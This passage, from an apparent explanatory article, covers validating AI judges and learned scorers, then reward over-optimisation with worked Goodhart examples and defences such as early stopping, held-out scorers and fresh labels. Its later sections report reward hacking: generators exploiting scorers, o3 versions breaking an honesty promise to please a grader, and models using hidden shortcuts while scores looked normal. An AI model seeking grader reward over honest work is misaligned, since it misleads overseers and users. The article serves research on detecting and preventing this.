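To validate that average, the researchers had two AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, compare pairs of systems on 50 problems, with each pair presented in both orders. Agreement between the judges was only 0.32, and their verdicts changed with the order 24% of the time. The combined score's agreement was 0.60 with Flash and 0.40 with Pro.

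Much of the disagreement was about when to declare a tie. In one comparison, Pro called 36 of the 50 cases ties and Flash called five, so they could have given the same verdict in at most 19 cases, even if they had never contradicted each other about a winner. A developer who used only one of these judges couldn't notice the disagreement. Sourav and colleagues conclude that AI judges shouldn't count as ground truth here.

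Their data also show a problem with one of the six measures, which is meant to show whether a proposal addresses the stated problem. The solutions from the published papers averaged 0.11 on it, compared with 0.26 for the best AI system. Copying the wording of the problem into an answer raised the score by 0.13, so the measure seems to reward repetition, although the combined score fell. Planted cases like these can expose a bad scorer with little effort, but they can't show that the remaining measures match an expert's opinion.

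In the other study, people supplied the labels. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) wanted an AI judge for ChatInvent, an assistant that AstraZeneca's chemists use to design molecules and plan how to make them. Five researchers in AI for chemistry rated ChatInvent's answers to 30 questions on completeness, relevance, clarity and whether it stayed within its role. Five questions appeared twice, and the raters gave the same score both times in 82% of cases.

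Agreement between raters, measured by Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.63 for completeness but only 0.12 to 0.27 for the other three qualities. Pooling all four gave a respectable 0.54, partly because it counted differences between the qualities as agreement between raters. One rater marked only one answer as failing to stay in role while another marked 13, so they apparently interpreted the instructions differently.

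The best of four AI judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the raters' majority vote more than the raters agreed with each other. Granqvist and colleagues warn that this comparison isn't symmetric, for the same reason as with the song listeners. Gemini was stricter than the majority in all seven disagreements about completeness and more generous in all four about clarity. In several of the completeness cases, it took marks off for a missing column that the raters hadn't thought important enough to penalise.

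They then put 20 of the human-rated examples into the judge's instructions and tested the judge on the other ten. Its alignment score, which gives half credit for near misses, rose from 0.80 to 0.86. With ten questions scored on four qualities, that amounts to five one-step corrections among 40 scores. The improvement is plausible but could easily be luck, and they had already used all 30 questions to choose the model. The raters judged whether the assistant's answers were complete and clear, not whether its molecules were good.

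### A minimum validation protocol

A developer doesn't need a large study to avoid most of these problems. The following steps would be a reasonable minimum for a scorer that will label preference pairs or select outputs:

1. **Decide what the scorer will be used for, and test that.** If it will choose between outputs from one generator, the test pairs should come from one generator. A test across generators could be passed by recognising the generator.
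2. **Draw about 200 pairs at random from the outputs the scorer will actually face.** A random sample includes the close pairs that a hand-picked set would miss. With one label per pair, the margin of error at 75% accuracy is about six percentage points.
3. **Keep these pairs out of training, prompt-writing and the choice of model.** Otherwise the result partly measures how well the developer fitted the test.
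4. **Get labels from at least three people who resemble the eventual users.** One label per pair can't reveal disagreement, and another group may have different standards. For short programs at 7.8 minutes each, 600 labels would take 78 hours. For pairs of 20-second music clips, listening would take less than seven.
5. **Hide the scorer's answer, randomise the order and allow "either is fine".** This prevents deference, cancels order effects and separates ties from preferences.
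6. **Repeat about 30 pairs with the same people a week later, and collect ten labels on another 50.** The repeats help to distinguish mistakes from taste, and the extra labels help to locate the ceiling.
7. **Report accuracy, kappa or alpha, the tie rate and human agreement together.** A figure of 70% could be excellent for songs and poor for walking animations. Separate results for each group of users and each generator would show whether the average hides a failure.
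8. **Run the alternative annotator test, or the version for changing groups of raters.** It compares the scorer and a person against the same target, which the raw percentages don't.
9. **Swap the order of the outputs, and plant some cases with a known answer.** A long but empty answer or a program with a hidden bug can expose a bias that is too rare to appear in 200 random pairs.
10. **Repeat the check on new pairs whenever the generator changes, including after training on the scorer.** The original result applies only to outputs like the ones people judged.

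## What happens when a model is optimised against the scorer

A test set shows how well a scorer rates outputs like the ones in the set, but optimising a generator against the scorer produces different outputs. Training and best-of-N selection both favour the highest-scoring outputs, which can score highly because they are good or because the scorer overrates them.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this usually happens during training. Early on, outputs that score higher are mostly better. Strong optimisation then moves the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the scorer's training data, where the score depends mainly on superficial signs of quality.

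### How much of a higher score is real

If true quality and the proxy score are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.7, the scorer picks the better of two random outputs about 75% of the time, which is close to what the best music scorers achieve.

Now use it for best-of-16 selection. The highest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so that is how much the score rises. Quality rises by only 0.7 times as much:

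$$\text{gain in quality} = \rho \times \text{gain in score} = 0.7 \times 1.77 \approx 1.24$$

The other 0.53 is overrating. It grows with N, but under these assumptions quality keeps rising too, so more selection never does harm.

Rare but very large errors change that. A scorer might judge quality perfectly except for one output in 1,000, which has a glitch that earns it an enormous score whatever its quality. If a batch contains an output with the glitch, that output scores highest and is selected, though its quality is only average. The table compares the two scorers, in standard deviations.

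| N | Score gain, normal errors | Quality gain, normal errors | Quality gain, rare glitches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 1.19 |
| 5,000 | 3.68 | 2.57 | 0.02 |

The second scorer is much better at first but almost worthless by N = 5,000. It would still pass nearly any test, because it ranks 99.9% of random pairs correctly. A test of 200 pairs has a 67% chance of containing no glitch.

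### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. They write the score as true quality plus an error. The chance of an extreme error shrinks at least exponentially with its size if the errors are light-tailed, as in a normal distribution, but more slowly if they are heavy-tailed. When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score therefore most likely comes from one huge error.

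Suppose the scorer's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail. If a developer keeps only outputs above some score and raises that threshold without limit, the average quality of the outputs kept falls back to the average for all outputs, because their high scores come from error rather than quality.

The KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving away from its starting point, doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose the starting model produces an output that the scorer overrates by 1,000 points once in a billion times. A model that produces it once in 100 times gains 10 points on average, at a KL divergence of only about 0.15, compared with about 1.84 for best-of-16 selection. If the starting model produces an output overrated by a million points once in $10^{18}$ times, producing one every 100,000 outputs gains the same 10 points at a divergence of about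 0.0003. When the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can therefore reach any average score for almost no penalty. When the errors are normally distributed, outputs this overrated are so rare from the starting model that the penalty for producing them would be prohibitive.

The proof shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues also checked two open reward models for text for heavy tails, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. When they searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. They couldn't search every sequence, and scorers for molecules or motion may have different tails.

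Light tails in the scorer's errors are enough to protect quality only if the errors are independent of quality, and they usually aren't. In one of the paper's examples, the scorer is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for middling ones, so the highest scores go to middling outputs with large positive errors. With enough selection, almost every selected output is within one standard deviation of average quality, even though the errors are normally distributed with mean zero.

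### The experiment with a model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of over-optimisation. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the "true" score, because each point on a curve needs many labels and paying people for them would have been too expensive. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of text responses, and they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each small scorer and checked the results with the large one.

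The true score first rose and later fell, while the small scorer's own score kept climbing. Two formulas fitted the true score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. For best-of-N selection, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

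Larger scorers and more labels both raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled comparisons, scorers of every size were barely better than guessing, and optimising against them achieved little. This is discouraging for fields where experts supply the labels, although the threshold probably depends on the task and the scorer's design. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation than a smaller one, but didn't over-optimise more.

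Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike the scorer's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the scorer may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps.

Using a model in place of people leaves out part of the problem. The large scorer had none of the inconsistency that people show when they get tired or change their minds. It was also built in the same way as the small scorers, so their scores may have agreed with its scores more than they would have agreed with people's judgments. The experiment also can't detect cases where people's labels differ from what they want, as when they choose a program that only looks correct.

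Later work supports the rise and fall more than it supports the exact formulas. Generators of human motion and music both followed the pattern in the MotionCritic and MusicRL experiments. Kwa and colleagues note that light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't cause any decline. They think the most likely explanation for the decline is that the errors depend on quality, so the features a scorer overrates tend to make outputs worse. Heavy tails in OpenAI's reward models would also explain it.

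### Motions, molecules and pictures that exploit a scorer

In *EasyTune*, Tan, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained motion generators to raise a score for how well each movement matched its description. They improved the scorer, a retrieval model, without anyone labelling pairs, by finding recordings it had wrongly matched to a description and teaching it to prefer the right ones.

Moderate training against the scorer improved the generators. One generator's FID fell from 0.473 to 0.132, and raters preferred the tuned generators' motions. With too much training, the generator exploited the scorer. When asked for a person who stands up, lifts their right foot and sets it down, it produced someone who kept lifting the foot. When asked for someone who squats, then stands up and moves forward, it produced someone moving forward while squatting. Both motions contain the actions in the text, but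 the first repeats an action and the second merges two.

Even the successful version's automatic scores show a possible sign of this. Its motions were closest to their own description 58.1% of the time, compared with 51.1% for real recordings. The descriptions were written for those recordings, so a generator that scores higher than the recordings may be exaggerating the features the measure detects.

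The researchers also checked whether their scorer could recognise realistic movement. It rated a real recording above a generated motion in 48 of 50 cases. But the generated motions came from a generator that hadn't yet been trained against the scorer, so the test can't show whether the scorer would detect the faults that such training introduces.

Chemists have met the same problem with property predictors. In *On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization* (2019), Renz and colleagues rescored generated molecules with control predictors not used in the optimisation. The control scores lagged behind the score the generator was maximising. *Explaining and Avoiding Failure Modes in Goal-Directed Generation of Small Molecules* (2022) attributed the gap to the predictors rather than the generators, and found that more suitable predictors could close it. Whatever the cause, the optimised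 score overstated how good the molecules were. Nahal and colleagues' DRD2 predictor also overrated its generator's top molecules.

Image generators provide the clearest evidence about combining scorers. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained one generator separately on a human-preference scorer, an object detector and a model that checks whether the picture matches the request. Training on the preference scorer alone produced garish, over-saturated pictures, and training on either of the others produced plain scenes with little besides the requested objects. Training on the preference scorer and the detector together was steadier, but the pictures were still over-saturated.

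Every version also produced malformed objects, such as duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs, each with one well-formed picture and one malformed one. The preference scorer rated the well-formed picture higher in 53% of pairs, and the detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. Neither reliably identified malformed objects, so adding their scores together couldn't help much with this fault.

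A scorer built to spot malformed objects, using about 200 example pictures, was right 80% of the time. Adding it to the preference scorer and the detector raised a benchmark's realism score from 0.48 to 0.58 but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.60 to 0.52. The researchers had to notice the fault before they could build a scorer for it. That is easy when a picture shows a person with a bear's head, but much harder when the fault is in a molecule.

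### Models that learn what their grader wants

Training makes these generators produce high-scoring outputs more often, even if they have no information about the scorer. A capable language model could also infer what its scorer rewards and deliberately produce that. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

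Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that left out safety training. The difficulty is that a model trying to please its grader and one trying to do what its developers want behave identically when the two want the same thing. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed:

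1. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewards one behaviour and the users or developers prefer the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how much their behaviour differed.

Training on documents has an advantage over putting the grader's preference in the prompt, because a model may recognise the prompt as a test. Setting the grader's preference against the users' also matters, because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too. The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please one party, and it identified the right party.

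In one task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions also followed the grader more on trivial style choices, such as which quotation marks to use.

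Deliberately training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

These results don't show how the released o3 behaves, because the tested versions had no safety training. They also mostly cover coding, where the researchers expected the effect to be strongest. Some difference between the two sets of documents besides their content about the grader could have influenced the models. Still, the difference of 78 percentage points on the promise task is large enough to take seriously.

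A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests why this might develop during training. The paper hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out rare. One possible reason is that a trick for one kind of task helps only on that kind, while working out what the grader rewards helps on all of them. The o3 results fit this hypothesis but don't test it, because the researchers compared stages of one run rather than runs with different amounts of variety.

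Reward-seeking does less damage when people can easily check the result. If an animated character keeps lifting its foot, a viewer will notice and label the clip as bad. But the grader and the developers can both miss a security hole. A model that aims for a high score then has no reason to fix the hole, unlike one that aims for secure code. Later labels won't correct this behaviour either, because the people providing them can't see the problem.

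Ordinary performance measures may look fine while a model learns to exploit its scorer. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports cases in which a model's normal score held steady or improved while it used a hidden shortcut more often. Some shortcuts also became harder to remove once learned. For now this concern applies mainly to code and to language models that design molecules. A small motion generator can exploit its scorer but has no obvious way to reason about what the scorer rewards.

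### Penalties and early stopping

KL penalties are the standard defence, but the evidence for them is modest. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty raised the small scorer's score at a given KL divergence without improving the true score. The penalty made training settle earlier, with much the same effect as stopping it early, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. MotionCritic's fine-tuning included a penalty and still over-optimised against the scorer.

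In Tan and colleagues' experiments, adding a penalty made the motions slightly more varied but worsened FID from 0.132 to 0.172 and increased memory use by about a third. They say the penalty also reduces the repeated and merged actions, but they don't report how often these occurred with and without it.

Stopping early takes less compute, and stopping slightly before quality peaks loses very little of the gain. Under Gao and colleagues' best-of-N formula, going 80% of the distance to the peak achieves 96% of the possible gain. If quality peaks at N = 1,000, this takes about 120 outputs.

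The hard part is knowing where the peak is, since the score being optimised keeps rising past it. A second scorer that plays no part in training can help. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained an image generator on CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text, and watched two human-preference scorers as well:

| Training steps | CLIP | HPS (preference) | HP (preference) |
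|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +3.4% | −0.1% | −0.1% |
| 300 | +6.6% | −2.6% | −1.0% |
| 400 | +7.3% | −2.8% | −4.4% |

Predicted preference barely fell during the first half of the gain in text match, and a developer who looked only at CLIP scores would have seen no reason to stop optimising.

### Several scorers

Averaging scorers reduces the errors they don't share. If four scorers each have a correlation of 0.7 with quality and their errors are independent, their average has a correlation of about 0.89 with quality. Best-of-16 selection using that average improves quality by 1.57 standard deviations, compared with 1.24 for a single scorer. If the scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the gain is only 1.37 standard deviations. Scorers trained on similar data probably share many errors, just as the image scorers all missed malformed objects.

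An average also lets a very high score on one measure make up for a low score on another. Ba and colleagues instead compare each picture with other attempts at the same request and push it towards those that are at least as good on every scorer. They argue that the highest achievable score varies by request, so aiming for the same high score on every request encourages cheating where that score is out of reach. They also drop weak scorers during training if an AI judge detects that the pictures are starting to get worse.

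People preferred the method's results in nearly 80% of comparisons, but only 17% of its pictures beat the original model's on all four scorers at once. The method also requires extra pictures for every request and an AI judge that can already recognise deterioration.

At least one scorer is worth keeping out of training as an independent check, preferably one that uses different information, such as a physics simulation for motion or a laboratory assay for molecules. When measures conflict, as they did when researchers optimised music generators against TuneJury, that is a reason to ask people to judge the outputs.

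### Fresh labels and blind comparisons

New human labels on the model's current outputs address the cause of the problem, because they show the scorer the kinds of output it has started to misjudge. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a developer splits training into $k$ rounds and retrains the scorer before each one, the final quality rises by

$$\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$$

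Going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four, so the first few updates help the most. This result comes from a calculation rather than an experiment, and it assumes that every round follows the same curve.

The study by Nahal and colleagues gives some direct support, though feedback from only one of the three chemists clearly improved the molecules. New labels correct only mistakes the labeller can recognise.

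Repeated rounds of labelling also take a lot of time. For short programs, five rounds of 200 pairs with three labels each would take about 390 hours. A developer could save time by concentrating on the outputs whose scores have risen most since the last round, which are likely to include the overrated ones, and adding a few random outputs.

The last defence is to have people compare the final model with other versions without knowing which is which. These raters should not be the people who supplied the training labels. A scorer learns some of its labellers' personal standards, so they may approve of outputs that others would dislike.

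An over-optimised model can still beat the original, so it should also be compared with versions from earlier in training. By Gao and colleagues' best-of-N formula, the model stays better than the original until it has moved twice as far away as it should. Detecting a small decline takes several hundred comparisons.

Raters also need to see the request. Those who judged MotionCritic's fine-tuned generator didn't, so they couldn't notice that the generator was following requests less well. For code, even a well-run comparison would miss most security flaws if ordinary developers did the judging. Checking for those flaws requires security specialists and attempts to break the program.
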